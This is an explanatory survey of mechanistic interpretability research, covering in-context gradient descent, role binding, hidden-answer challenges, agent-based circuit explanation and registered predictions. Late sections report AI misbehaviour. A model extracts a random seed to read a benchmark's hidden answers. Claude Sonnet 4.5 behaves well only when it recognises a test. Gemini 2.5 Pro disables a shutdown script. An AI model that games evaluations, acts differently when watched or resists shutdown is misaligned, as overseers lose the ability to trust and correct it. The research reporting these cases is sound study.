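Another theory did specify a procedure. Suppose a prompt gives several pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ that follow an unknown linear rule, and then a new input $x$. One way to predict its output is to fit the rule by gradient descent, the method that also trains networks. Starting with the rule $w = 0$, one step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared error gives $w = \eta\sum_i y_i x_i$, so the prediction is

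$$w\cdot x = \eta\sum_i y_i\,(x_i\cdot x).$$

An attention head can compute exactly this if it leaves out the softmax, the function that normally makes attention weights sum to one. The head uses $x$ as its query, each $x_i$ as a key, and each $\eta y_i$ as the information it copies. For example, for the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and the new input 3, the sum is $2\times3 + 4\times6 = 30$, and a step size of 0.2 gives the correct answer, 6.

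Johannes von Oswald and colleagues published this construction in 2023 in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*. The construction assumes that each $x_i$ and $y_i$ share a position. If they are in separate positions, an earlier layer has to bring them together, much as a previous-token head does for an induction head.

The construction proves only that suitable weights exist. To test whether training produces them, the researchers trained single attention layers without a softmax on many random linear problems. The layers' predictions, and their responses to small changes in the input, nearly matched those of one well-tuned step of gradient descent. This agrees with a stated expectation about the procedure the layers would use. However, Mahankali and colleagues later proved that for standard random inputs, one step of gradient descent is the best that such a layer can do, so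 there was little else a well-trained layer could have learned.

Deeper networks of this type did better than plain gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues could explain the networks' performance with a variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs at each step, which makes later steps more effective. This partly matched their expectation, because the networks took repeated steps but also made a correction that the basic construction lacks.

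Ordinary transformers have a softmax and MLP layers, so they can implement more algorithms. Ekin Akyürek and colleagues constructed weights that implement gradient descent and others that implement ridge regression, which solves for the rule directly and penalises large coefficients. They then trained ordinary transformers on linear problems. The method that best described the networks' predictions varied with network depth and the noise in the data, and large networks came close to the predictions of an ideal Bayesian statistician. However, matching predictions alone can't show which procedure a network uses.

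Fu and colleagues compared the intermediate predictions as well, and found that they improved from layer to layer at about the rate of Newton's method, which uses the curvature of the error and needs far fewer steps than gradient descent. Researchers therefore don't know how ordinary transformers solve these linear problems.

Pretrained language models differ even more from the original construction. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi compared giving LLaMA-7B examples in a prompt with training it on the same examples by gradient descent, and found that the two changed its predictions differently. Gao and Gao's circuit for labelling sentences contained no gradient descent step. Neither study rules out gradient descent for every task, so this case is also unresolved, but the evidence so far is against gradient descent as a general account of how these models learn from prompts.

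### A theorem that also covers random weights

Some results about what a transformer can compute apply so widely that they reveal nothing about training. In *Transformers are Bayesian Networks*, Coppola (2026) proved two theorems about belief propagation, a method in which connected variables repeatedly combine evidence from their neighbours. The theorems concern transformers whose MLP layers use the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

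One theorem gives explicit weights that make a transformer carry out belief propagation exactly. Like the constructions for gradient descent, it shows that a transformer can run a particular algorithm. The other theorem shows that a sigmoid transformer with any weights performs a weighted form of belief propagation on a graph that those weights define.

The second theorem applies equally to an untrained network with random weights, so no trained network could contradict it. It therefore can't count as a matched expectation, although it sounds much stronger than the first. To explain a particular network, a researcher would still need to work out what the variables in its graph stand for and why training connected them that way.

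Coppola also proved that a sigmoid transformer must have the exact belief-propagation weights if it gives exact probabilities for every input. This result could identify a trained network's algorithm, but Coppola's trained networks did not meet its strict condition. On new graphs, they came within three decimal places of the right probabilities.

### Binding words to roles

A representation of "cats chase dogs" can't just add up vectors for the three words, because "dogs chase cats" would then get the same representation. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed a solution called a tensor product representation. It pairs each word, or filler, with a role such as subject or object. If $f_i$ is the vector for a filler and $r_i$ the vector for its role, the whole structure is

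$$E = W\Big(\sum_i f_i\otimes r_i\Big)+b.$$

The product $f_i\otimes r_i$ is a table containing every number in $f_i$ multiplied by every number in $r_i$. The tables are added together, and $W$ and $b$ turn the sum into an ordinary vector. For example, if the letters A and C are the numbers 1 and 3, and the roles "first" and "second" are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, then CA becomes $(3,1)$ and AC becomes $(1,3)$.

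Smolensky proposed this as a way to design networks. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), including Smolensky, tested whether ordinary networks learn it by themselves. They chose the fillers and roles, then fitted the vectors, $W$ and $b$ so that the formula reproduced a network's internal representations as closely as possible. Finally, they replaced the real representation with the formula's output, ran the rest of the network, and checked whether its answers changed.

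In one test, a recurrent network read a list of letters, compressed it into a single vector and wrote the list backwards. The researchers also tested other small networks and seven language models, including GPT-2-XL, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 27B. They studied OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b most closely, on arithmetic, logic, computer code and language. In all these networks, replacing the real representations with the formula changed behaviour little or not at all.

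A good fit alone is weak evidence of a general method for combining words and roles. If the filler and role vectors are long enough, $W$ can assign an unrelated vector to every combination of a word and a role, and the fit then shows only that the representation is a sum of separate parts. McCoy and colleagues therefore left some combinations out when they fitted the formula, for example by using sentences that contained "scientist" but never as the subject. The formula still worked for sentences in which "scientist" was the subject, which it could not have done with an unrelated vector for each combination.

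The researchers also edited the model's representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", moving "clever" from the subject's adjective role to the object's. The model then behaved as if the input were "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". The model therefore uses this role structure, and the result matches a stated expectation about encoding.

These tests don't show how the network computes its representations, because the formula replaces that process. They also don't show how the network uses them. A representation may bind 4 to the first position in "4 − 7" and 7 to the second, but the model still has to subtract, and it could do so by the school method, with waves or with a collection of heuristics. Different sets of roles may also fit equally well. If every list has five letters, numbering the positions from the left or from the right gives exactly the same fit, although the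 two would suggest different procedures for reversing the list.

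## Hidden-answer tests and registered predictions

The researchers who derived algorithms from theory also judged whether their networks contained them. In a stricter test of whether an explanation is right, somebody else knows the answer and keeps it secret until the researchers have committed to their explanation. Researchers can also file dated predictions before they collect their data, so that others can check whether they expected what they found.

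### Casper's secret rules

In February 2023, the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper released two small networks trained on data labeled by secret rules. He had argued that interpretability researchers chose problems that were too easy, and he asked them to work out each rule and show how the network applied it.

The image network sorted pictures of handwritten digits into two classes and got 95.58% of the test images right. Casper hinted that the rule could be stated in one sentence and that a certain picture of a handwritten 1 might help.

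Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn examined the network's last hidden layer, which has 200 neurons. When they plotted the images along the two directions in which the layer's activations varied most, the points formed a V, with class 0 near the corner and class 1 along the two arms. The neurons behind one arm responded to the shape of a 1, and those behind the other responded to the same shape with light and dark swapped. The picture from the hint lay at the far end of the first arm.

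This suggested that the rule measured similarity to that picture. If $x_i$ is the brightness of pixel $i$ in an image, and $c_i$ is the brightness of the same pixel in the hint on a scale from 0 to 1, the score is

$$s(x)=\sum_i x_i\left(c_i-\tfrac12\right).$$

Ink in an image raises its score where the 1 also has ink and lowers it elsewhere. The image belongs to class 0 if its score is between −17,305 and −7,762, and to class 1 otherwise. This rule agreed with the network on 96.2% of images, and Casper confirmed that it was the right one.

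The network implements the rule with 48 neurons that detect the 1 and 31 that detect its negative. Neutralising either group reduced performance to chance on the images that group should detect and barely affected performance on the other images. Under causal scrubbing, 93 to 94% of the network's labels stayed the same.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn recorded no guess about the mechanism, so the expectation has to be reconstructed. A specialist would have expected a network that learned the labels this well to compute something close to the rule. It did, so the case counts as a match on quantities. Casper's confirmation makes the evidence unusually good, though the hint revealed the picture the rule depends on.

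The second network was a one-layer transformer that took two numbers from 0 to 112 and answered true or false. Casper trained it on half of the possible pairs, using code from Nanda's work on modular addition, and reported 97.27% accuracy on the other half. Anyone who knew Nanda's work might have expected to find another neat formula.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn concluded that there was none. They fixed the attention weights at their averages, and the network still gave the same answer for 92.9% of pairs. With attention fixed, each number simply adds its own vector to the residual stream, and only two directions in the sum mattered much. For inputs $a$ and $b$, the positions along those directions are

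$$u=f_1(a)+g_1(b),\qquad v=f_2(a)+g_2(b),$$

and the network answers "true" roughly when both $u$ and $v$ exceed a threshold. Each of the four functions is just a list with one value per number, and training can set every value separately. The team therefore argued that the network had memorised the labels in compressed form and filled in the missing pairs from similar ones. On this account it had never learned the secret rule, so nobody could read the rule from its weights.

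Causal scrubbing supported the two-threshold account, since accuracy over all pairs fell only from 98.6% to 94.1%. Casper declared the challenge solved but counted the failure to recover the rule as a limitation. If networks often interpolate, a researcher can understand a network thoroughly and still learn little about the problem it solves.

Another researcher, who by then knew the secret rule, thought the network did have a coherent algorithm. For any fixed first number, the correct answer changes at most twice as the second number increases. Many neurons seemed to push the answer towards "true" or "false" for a stretch of second numbers at one end of the range, and four hand-picked neurons out of 1,024 reproduced 98.7% of the network's answers. Attention also mattered more than the first team had thought. Restoring it in two of the eight heads raised agreement with the full network from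 92.9% to 98.9%. But this researcher had not independently tested the proposed algorithm and was not certain it was correct, so the case is unresolved. The two accounts may also be compatible, because the network could use this pattern and still memorise roughly where the answer switches for each first number.

### Networks with a program built in

Casper knew the rule behind the labels but not how the networks had implemented it. *Tracr* (2023) made it possible to know both by introducing a compiler that turns programs written in RASP, a small language for describing transformer computations, into the weights of a working transformer. One such program computes the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. For the input c, x, a, the correct output is 0, 1/2, 1/3. In the compiled transformer, an MLP layer marks each x, and an attention head averages the marks.

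Compiled weights don't look much like trained ones. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that compiled transformers use only hard attention, in which a head either selects a position or ignores it. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) trained a model to translate compiled weights back into RASP. Its output matched the original program exactly in more than 30% of cases and did the same thing as the original in more than 70%.

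InterpBench is a collection of test networks made by retraining compiled transformers so that their weights and activations resemble those of ordinary trained networks, while each component keeps its assigned job. The networks can show how well researchers, or their software, recover an algorithm that is known to be there. Since people chose these algorithms, the networks can't show whether training produces what researchers expect, so they don't count toward any of the four outcomes.

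In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested language-model agents on 84 InterpBench circuits with 163 components. They told the agents which components belonged to each circuit and showed them a few inputs and outputs. For each component, an agent made observations, proposed a role, and wrote code to test the proposal by intervening on the network. If the test refuted the proposal, the agent could try again, for up to three rounds in total. It then assigned the component to one of five broad types and described its role. Finally, the agent described the task of the whole circuit.

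| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct type of component | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of role description (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct description of the task | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

Labelling every component with the most common type would have been right 44% of the time, so the result in the first row is less impressive than it looks. The descriptions are harder to get right by chance, and even the best model averaged only slightly above "partially correct".

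The three stronger models' hypotheses nearly always followed from their observations, but the models made more mistakes when testing those hypotheses. In a circuit that flags spam words, one agent suggested that an MLP layer recognised spam by combining features from earlier tokens, when the layer actually checks each word separately. The agent's planned test would have shown whether the layer mattered for spam words, but not whether it combined features. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests, but almost half of its code failed to run, often because of mistakes such as arrays with the wrong shape.

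An agent could also guess the task from the input and output examples without understanding the network. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent running the same Claude model as their own system. It identified as many tasks as their system did, but intervened on the network in only 15 cases. In four cases it never loaded the network. A correct description of the task is therefore weak evidence that an agent has found the mechanism.

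Khan and colleagues also tried a circuit for adding three numbers that other researchers had found in Llama 3 8B. Human raters judged Claude's descriptions correct for eight of ten components, GPT-5.4's for six, and Gemini's for one. Gemini often assumed that a component caused the answer because the answer was visible in that component's activations.

### Working on weights without running the network

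A more capable model can sometimes work from a network's weights without running it. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026), in *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the weights of small networks and asked it to analyse, repair, merge or otherwise change the networks. It could run a network at most 50 times per problem and could not train anything. It passed 1,218 of 1,461 scored problems (83%), including 570 for which it never ran the network. The score excludes 149 other misses because nobody had shown that those problems were solvable under the rules. Counting them as failures would lower the rate to 76%.

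In one task, a recurrent network of about 20 units contained six counters that restarted after different numbers of steps. Astra had to work out how many steps each output would take to start repeating. The answer could be more than $10^{13}$, but one run showed only 1,024 steps. Astra read the counters from the weights and combined them using the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. It passed all 20 versions of this task without running the network.

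Most of the problems required a changed network rather than an explanation. The 186 tasks closest to reverse-engineering required finding some property of a network, and Astra passed 125 of them. It passed all 60 in which the weights, sometimes with a stated statistical model, determined the answer, but only 65 of the 126 in which the answer depended on real data it had no access to.

Astra passed all 478 benchmark problems in which people had written the weights with a program. Of its 243 failures, 241 involved weights learned from data, and the other two required writing a classifier from scratch. In one set of failures, on ten networks, Astra had to combine pairs of similar dog breeds into single classes. It averaged the two breeds' weights, which diluted the score of whichever breed the photograph showed. Taking the larger weight at each position would have worked for eight of the ten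 networks. Astra had not tested its answer for any of the ten.

This comparison mixes two differences, because in 228 of the failures the answer also depended on unseen data. On problems with learned weights, GPT-6 Astra failed 31% of the time when the answer depended on such data, but only 6% when it didn't. Newer models may also have less trouble with learned weights. On 30 problems chosen from those GPT-6 Astra did worst on, GPT-6.2 Astra passed 29, compared with 13 for GPT-6 Astra. Choosing the problems this way exaggerates the improvement, but every commercial model passed all nine problems with constructed weights, so they differed only on those with learned weights.

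The study also shows that it is hard to keep an answer secret from a capable model. In early versions of some tasks, training had left part of the random starting weights unchanged. Astra tried 25 times to use these weights to work out the random number generator's seed and succeeded 15 times. In one case it reconstructed the generator's full internal state, regenerated the starting weights and read off the hidden answers. The researchers excluded these solutions and rebuilt the tasks. Astra had passed one of the tasks four out of five times, but never passed the rebuilt version.

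### Why a planted program is easier to find

The person who writes a program and the person who later looks for it tend to think of the same methods, so a planted program that counts, sorts or matches tokens is likely to be among the first hypotheses anyone tries. Training isn't biased toward familiar methods, as the clock-face adder showed. InterpBench makes the weights look more natural, but people or compilers still wrote the programs. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that these circuits are smaller and more algorithmic than many in ordinary language models.

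A written program also uses no more parts than it needs. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) compared a hand-written solution with a trained one on a task that involved reading three types of bracket, tracking how deeply they were nested, and reporting any mismatch. The hand-written solution used three attention heads and 15 neurons. The trained two-layer transformer had a head that counted depth and another that matched bracket types, as McCann's design proposed, but it used all eight heads to varying degrees and all 256 neurons in each layer. This partly matches McCann's stated expectation, which included the main roles but not the spread of the computation over so many parts.

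In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) studied small transformers trained on algorithmic tasks. They rewrote each network as an equivalent RASP program, which could be very complicated, then used interventions to look for a small part of it that could do the task alone. They often found a simple program in networks that also worked on longer inputs than those in training. Earlier theory had linked success on longer inputs to tasks with simple RASP programs, so these networks match a reconstructed expectation. The result doesn't extend to networks that fail on longer inputs, and nobody has shown that a large language model is simple in this sense.

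### Predicting a mechanism on new data

In ordinary research nobody knows the answer in advance, but researchers can still commit to a prediction before they see the results. Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, did this for a mechanism in language models. They studied mathematical solutions in which a model writes one wrong plus or minus sign but does everything else correctly. In one example, this error led Qwen2.5 72B to give a determinant as 323 instead of 83.

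The researchers decoded the residual stream after each layer as if the model had to answer immediately, and measured how much higher the logit was for the sign the model wrote than for the other sign. In five models from 14 to 72 billion parameters, this gap usually peaked in the last quarter of the layers, whether the sign was right or wrong. In Qwen, two late layers pushed towards a minus whichever sign the model was writing, and a layer between them counteracted this when the model wrote a plus. A late layer in Llama 3.3 70B instead strengthened whichever sign was already ahead.

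The researchers used a first batch of 1,000 solutions to choose the layers, the residual-stream direction that represented the sign, and the thresholds for success. They recorded these choices before scoring 2,253 new solutions, and 23 of 29 checks passed. On integration problems, subtracting the sign direction corrected 13 of 14 wrongly written minus signs in Llama. The same intervention had almost no effect in Phi-4, although Phi-4 also determines the sign late. Phi-4 spreads this computation over about 15 layers, and the leading sign is ahead by a much larger margin.

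This case partly matched a registered expectation. The researchers had already found the mechanism in the first batch, so the checks show that it holds for new solutions but not that anyone would have predicted it. Registering the expectation before checking the second batch still mattered, because the researchers could not choose the layers or thresholds to suit that batch.

A threshold set in advance is useful only if an explanation can fail to meet it. McCann set four thresholds before analysing the bracket network, but then took the explanation from the network's trained weights, so the test comparing the explanation with those weights passed automatically. Two other tests compared the predicted and measured effects of interventions, but the prediction method was mathematically equivalent to the measurement, so these tests could not fail either. The fourth test compared the network's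 outputs with those of an exact algorithm, and the error was 1.74 times the limit. McCann openly reports this failure and the limitations of the other three tests.

### Ledgers about training and performance

Longer lists of registered predictions exist, but most of their entries are not about mechanisms. Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*, predicted which rules a small language model would keep during training. Their model learned to continue "Sue cried because" with "she" rather than "he", reaching 94% accuracy on such sentences by step 925. By step 3,500 it had returned to a general preference for "he" and its accuracy was near zero, although the training text still contained evidence for the rule. When the researchers trained the model on simple stories, where evidence for the rule is much more common, it kept the rule.

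They filed their predictions before reading the data and published the results by group:

| Subject of the predictions | Passed | Failed | Could not be scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot on the amount of training data | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Which rules survive in which texts | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Public models of different sizes | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| A theory of how much evidence a rule needs | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Mechanism | 3 | 1 | 2 |
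| Adding evidence to restore a rule | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Reversing evidence to destroy a rule | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Timing of the added evidence | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Destroying a second rule | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| New test sentences | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **22** | **12** | **8** |

Even the mechanism group says little about how the network computes. Its main measure is the average of

$$\log p(\text{she})-\log p(\text{he})$$

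over sentences that call for "she". One successful prediction was that this average would cross zero when accuracy collapsed. But the model counts as wrong on a test sentence when it gives "he" a higher probability than "she", so the two were likely to change together. Li and Sreedhar looked at individual attention heads only afterwards, in analyses they label exploratory. The ledger is good evidence about which rules survive, but it doesn't add a reverse-engineered algorithm to the cases here.

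Mishchenko and Gavrilin (2026) kept a longer log of 130 predictions in *LawKAN*. They built networks that contain the exact rule for combining rotations or other movements and learn only the rest. They tested these networks on tasks such as calibrating robot arms. Of the predictions, 83 met their threshold, 14 went in the predicted direction but fell short, and 29 were refuted. The other four were inconclusive, withdrawn or untested.

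Most of these predictions concern accuracy or training. One was that an error would grow by a factor of 4.0 ± 0.5, and the measured factor was 4.10. Another was that a richer version of the network would keep its error below 0.3° in every condition, but the error reached 0.497°. In one experiment, the trained weights came within 0.008 of values the researchers had derived by hand. That is close to a prediction about a mechanism, but the rule for combining rotations was already built in, so training only had to find the correct angles.

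Readers also need a way to check the dates. Li and Sreedhar published their registration document together with the code. Mishchenko and Gavrilin published their log but offer the dated journal behind it only on request. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a study of language models as judges, kept its predictions in a private repository and does not call this preregistration, because outsiders can't verify it.

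### Hit rates and bold predictions

In that study, 32 of the 83 units in the ledger (39%) met their thresholds. The rate was 64% for Mishchenko and Gavrilin and 79% for Agarwal and colleagues. Li and Sreedhar's rate was 65% of the predictions they could score, or 52% of all their predictions. These rates don't show which researchers understood their networks best, because making safer predictions can raise the rate.

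How much a successful prediction supports a hypothesis $H$ depends on the ratio

$$\frac{P(\text{result}\mid H)}{P(\text{result}\mid \text{not }H)}.$$

If a result is 90% likely under hypothesis $H$, the likelihood ratio is about 1.1 when the result is 80% likely if $H$ is false, and 9 when it is 10% likely if $H$ is false.

Sometimes a prediction should be compared with what other accounts would lead us to expect, rather than with chance. Li and Sreedhar predicted that a rule would get steadily weaker as they reversed more of its evidence, and the four points they measured fell in exactly that order, which would happen by chance once in 24 times. But on almost any account of learning, a model will follow a rule less if its training text contradicts the rule more often, so the result hardly favours their account over others. They made a riskier prediction that a second rule would survive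 equal amounts of evidence for and against it, but the rule didn't survive in any of three runs.

*Coverage, Not Credit* (2026), which tested a training method for language-model agents, reports that 19 of its 28 predictions succeeded. It calls the count "bookkeeping, not a success rate" because some criteria were stricter than others. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), a study of merging models, recorded how confident its researchers were in each of 14 predictions. Seven held, four failed and three had mixed results. Readers can use the stated confidence to check whether the researchers were overconfident, but not whether a rival would have predicted the same thing.

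The boldness of a prediction is easier to judge when a rival has also made one publicly. Olah's prediction that Othello-GPT had a linear representation is only one case, but Wattenberg expected the opposite, so one of them had to be wrong.

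## Selection of cases and the use of hypotheses on larger models

How often researchers guess a mechanism correctly depends partly on which networks they choose to study. Many of the solved networks perform tasks that people already know how to do, such as adding numbers, sorting lists or finding the name that occurs only once. Casper criticised this choice shortly before he released his two networks with secret rules. He argued that anyone can come up with a plausible mechanism for such tasks. But people use neural networks for problems they can't solve by writing a program, so success on tasks with obvious solutions is weak evidence about those problems.

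Casper thought the hard part of reverse-engineering was finding a good hypothesis, which he compared to writing a program automatically. Researchers had avoided this part by choosing easy tasks and having experts supply the hypotheses. He also complained that papers did not explain how researchers chose their tasks. If a team tries several tasks and reports only the one where its explanation works, that success is weaker evidence than it seems.

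Some of the cases fit this criticism. The circuit that GPT-2 small uses to find the indirect object carries out every step of the obvious method, while Nanda and his co-workers could not work out how a language model recalls which sport an athlete plays, a task with no obvious method.

Researchers can know how to do a task without knowing how a network does it. Most people can add on a clock face, yet Nanda did not foresee that the network would use sines and cosines. Claude 3.5 Haiku's method for adding 36 and 59 surprised the researchers who traced it. Even GPT-2 small's circuit for names had heads that opposed the right answer. Choosing easy tasks therefore did not guarantee a match, but it probably made matches more common, since researchers who misjudge how a network adds are unlikely to do better on tasks they can't describe themselves. However, predictions about hard tasks tend to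 be vaguer, and a vague prediction such as "the chess network looks ahead" is easier to get right than a full procedure for addition.

Simple tasks also let researchers check their methods. They could run the modular addition network on every possible input and compare rival explanations of the card-shuffling networks by what could be proved from each one. Casper accepted that the analyses of curve detectors and modular addition left little doubt, but he objected to how much of the field's effort went into such problems.

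There is less agreement about whether the findings carry over to larger models. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team leaves toy models and even GPT-2 small off its list of broadly useful settings, because it is too easy to end up studying quirks that won't generalise. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, however, credits the discovery of induction heads, which began in a two-layer model, with improving state-space models, an alternative to transformers.

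### Missing failures and popular surprises

The published cases are also a biased sample of the networks researchers have tried to explain. Barez and colleagues warn that papers often present selected examples and may leave out negative results, failures and how much of the behaviour an explanation covers. In a rare exception, the Anthropic team estimated that its graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of prompts.

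Unpublished failures probably make expectations look more accurate than they are. A researcher looking for an expected mechanism is more likely to give up if the network does something else. Surprising results have the opposite effect, because people are more likely to publish, read and repeat them.

An example with invented numbers shows how large these effects could be. Suppose researchers study 100 networks, 40 of which use the mechanism they expect. They explain 80% of those 40 but only 20% of the other 60, and readers hear about every surprising result but only half of the expected ones.

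| | Expected | Unexpected | Apparent match rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 networks | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| Only failures go missing | 32 | 12 | 73% |
| Only attention is uneven | 20 | 60 | 25% |
| Both | 16 | 12 | 57% |

In general, if $m$ is the true match rate and $r$ the apparent one,

$$\frac{r}{1-r}=\frac{m}{1-m}\times\frac{s_E}{s_U}\times\frac{a_E}{a_U},$$

where $s_E$ and $s_U$ are the chances of explaining a network with an expected or unexpected mechanism, and $a_E$ and $a_U$ are the chances that readers hear about the result. Nobody has measured these chances for interpretability research, so nobody can work back from the published match rate to the true one. The missing failures also hide unresolved cases. In the example, researchers fail to explain 56 of the 100 networks.

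A famous surprise can also lead to matches in later studies. The teams that found the waves from modular addition in recurrent networks and diffusion models had expected them, but only because of an earlier result that was itself a surprise. Researchers who keep returning to their field's best-known discovery will therefore seem to get better at prediction, even if they are no better at predicting how networks do new tasks.

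Popular results can also turn out to be partly wrong. In an interview with Wiblin recorded in July 2025, Nanda gave the example of a fact-editing method that researchers used to make a language model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When someone asked how to get to the tower, the model gave directions to Rome, so it looked as if the new fact had replaced the old one. Later work suggested that the edit had added a very strong signal for Rome and left the old fact in place. When someone mentioned the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model also output "Rome".

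Nanda also co-wrote *A Toy Model of Universality*, the first of the three papers explaining how networks combine shuffles. He told Wiblin, "I think I believe the third paper, but I'm not entirely sure." If researchers had stopped after the first paper, the case might have counted as a clear match.

### Testing a proposed mechanism

A researcher who proposes a mechanism before looking inside a model can say what result would count against it. McCann argues that setting numerical thresholds in advance also stops researchers from quietly replacing a failed claim with a weaker one, though the bracket network showed that thresholds help only if the test can fail. McCann credits such thresholds with revealing that a fast approximation to activation patching gave estimates that, late in training, were negatively correlated with patching's actual effects.

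Testing one mechanism in a large model can take a long time. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) describes a 2023 DeepMind study of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. After months of work, the researchers found a group of components that seemed to carry out a particular task. Those components did worse when the researchers changed the task's format slightly, so other parts of the model were probably also involved.

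Because several mechanisms may pass the same tests, this approach works best when researchers have good reason to think the correct mechanism is among their hypotheses.

### Letting a tool suggest the mechanism

Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs can show researchers things they were not looking for. Researchers found Claude 3.5 Haiku's rhyme planning this way. In another Anthropic project, researchers gave a model a secret goal and asked separate teams to find it. Teams with sparse autoencoders won, according to the summary of Wiblin's interview.

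The DeepMind team, which spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, still considers them powerful for discovering concepts that researchers weren't already looking for, but found them less useful for studying known concepts. The team had predicted that a classifier built on a few autoencoder features would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary probe, but this was mostly false. Hendrycks and Hiscott add that the autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. The team now recommends that researchers with a specific concept in mind build a dataset for it instead.

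These tools also depend on assumptions. Training penalises a sparse autoencoder for using many features at once. Suppose it has one feature for words that start with E and another for "elephant". It can use one fewer feature on the word "elephant" by letting the second feature represent both facts. The first then means "starts with E but isn't elephant". Nanda gives this as an example of a concept that the tool creates and no person would propose.

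The features also depend on the tool's training data. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which an autoencoder feature for refusing requests, found in chat conversations, did not carry over to ordinary web text. Barez and colleagues add that a mechanism missing from a substitute model may still exist in the original.

Computing resources are also a limit. DeepMind's autoencoders for Gemma 2, a family of open models, took 20 petabytes of storage and about as much computing power as training GPT-3.

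### Handing the search to agents

Casper thought researchers should automate the search for hypotheses, and that the AI safety community should prioritise no other kind of mechanistic work. One reader replied that full automation was too strict a requirement, since human ideas are so useful. The reader suggested it would be enough for the human work needed to grow much more slowly than the network.

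Language-model agents can now do much of this work. In Khan and colleagues' system, an agent must write a plan before it writes the code to test a hypothesis about a component. The plan states the specific prediction, the steps of the experiment and the result expected if the hypothesis is right. This resembles a small registered prediction for each component, although the agent has already observed the component before making the prediction.

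Agents make it easy to test many hypotheses, and therefore also to find false ones that pass. Suppose an agent tests 1,000 hypotheses, of which 10 are true. If all 10 pass and each false one has a 5% chance of passing, about 50 false ones will pass too, so only about one in six of the hypotheses that pass is true. If the agent tests the survivors again on independent data with the same error rate, about 10 true and 2 or 3 false ones will remain.

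Researchers disagree about whether such cheap experiments need registration. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) quotes an argument by Horton and colleagues that it offers little benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. They argued that high costs already discourage people in traditional research from trying one variation after another. The paper concludes that registration is useful for cheap experiments because it can replace the restraint that high costs provide. It also recommends that researchers disclose how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. The example of the 1,000 hypotheses supports this, since a reader who saw only the 60 successes could not tell how many were likely to be false.

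Barez and colleagues also warn that a model that explains thousands of features may repeat the same mistake in all of them, report mainly positive results, or tailor its explanations to users' apparent preferences. They suggest that experts review a random sample of perhaps 5% of the explanations, without knowing which ones the automatic checks have flagged, and that researchers test the system on components whose function they already know.

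More capable agents may not need to look inside the model. Barez and colleagues cite a study in which tools that translate activations into words gave agents no clear advantage over working from behaviour alone. *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026) calls it promising to let people question and edit models in ordinary language, but warns that a model's written reasoning does not reliably describe what it computes.

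Agents may not solve the problem of unexpected mechanisms either. A language model has learned from the same papers as its users, so it may propose the same mechanisms first. Its main advantage may be that it can keep searching after a person would have given up.

### Narrower checks

Google DeepMind's team announced at the end of November 2025 that it was moving away from complete reverse-engineering. In a talk on 1 December, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda argued for research tied to a concrete safety goal and measured on today's models.

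Nanda's main example came from Anthropic's pre-release testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it noticed one. Researchers found a direction in its activations that represented this awareness, and subtracting that direction raised the rate to about 8%. They did not need to know how the model recognises a test, and sparse autoencoders did no better than this simpler method.

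The DeepMind team recommends trying the simplest method first. When the team studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down, they began by reading the model's written reasoning. Gemini seemed confused about whether to finish its maths problems or allow the shutdown. When they told it that shutdown took priority, it always complied, and they ended the investigation.

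This approach still allows hypotheses. The team measures progress with proxy tasks, which use current models to stand in for a goal concerning future ones. If the goal is to understand something, the task can be to make and test a falsifiable prediction.

Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that full mechanisms are the wrong goal. They compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without following every molecule. A large model's weights take up terabytes, so nobody is likely to describe its behaviour fully in a paragraph. A short description would leave out the rare cases where safety problems often arise. They recommend working with patterns of activity across many neurons, which researchers can measure and change without tracing a circuit.

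This is a good argument against expecting a short explanation of a whole model, but a single behaviour may be much simpler, as the formula for modular addition shows. There may be no similarly short explanation of how models recall facts. Hendrycks and Hiscott also claim that no finding in the field has held up over time. That overstates the case, because later work added to the accounts of curve detectors and GPT-2's name circuit but kept their main parts.

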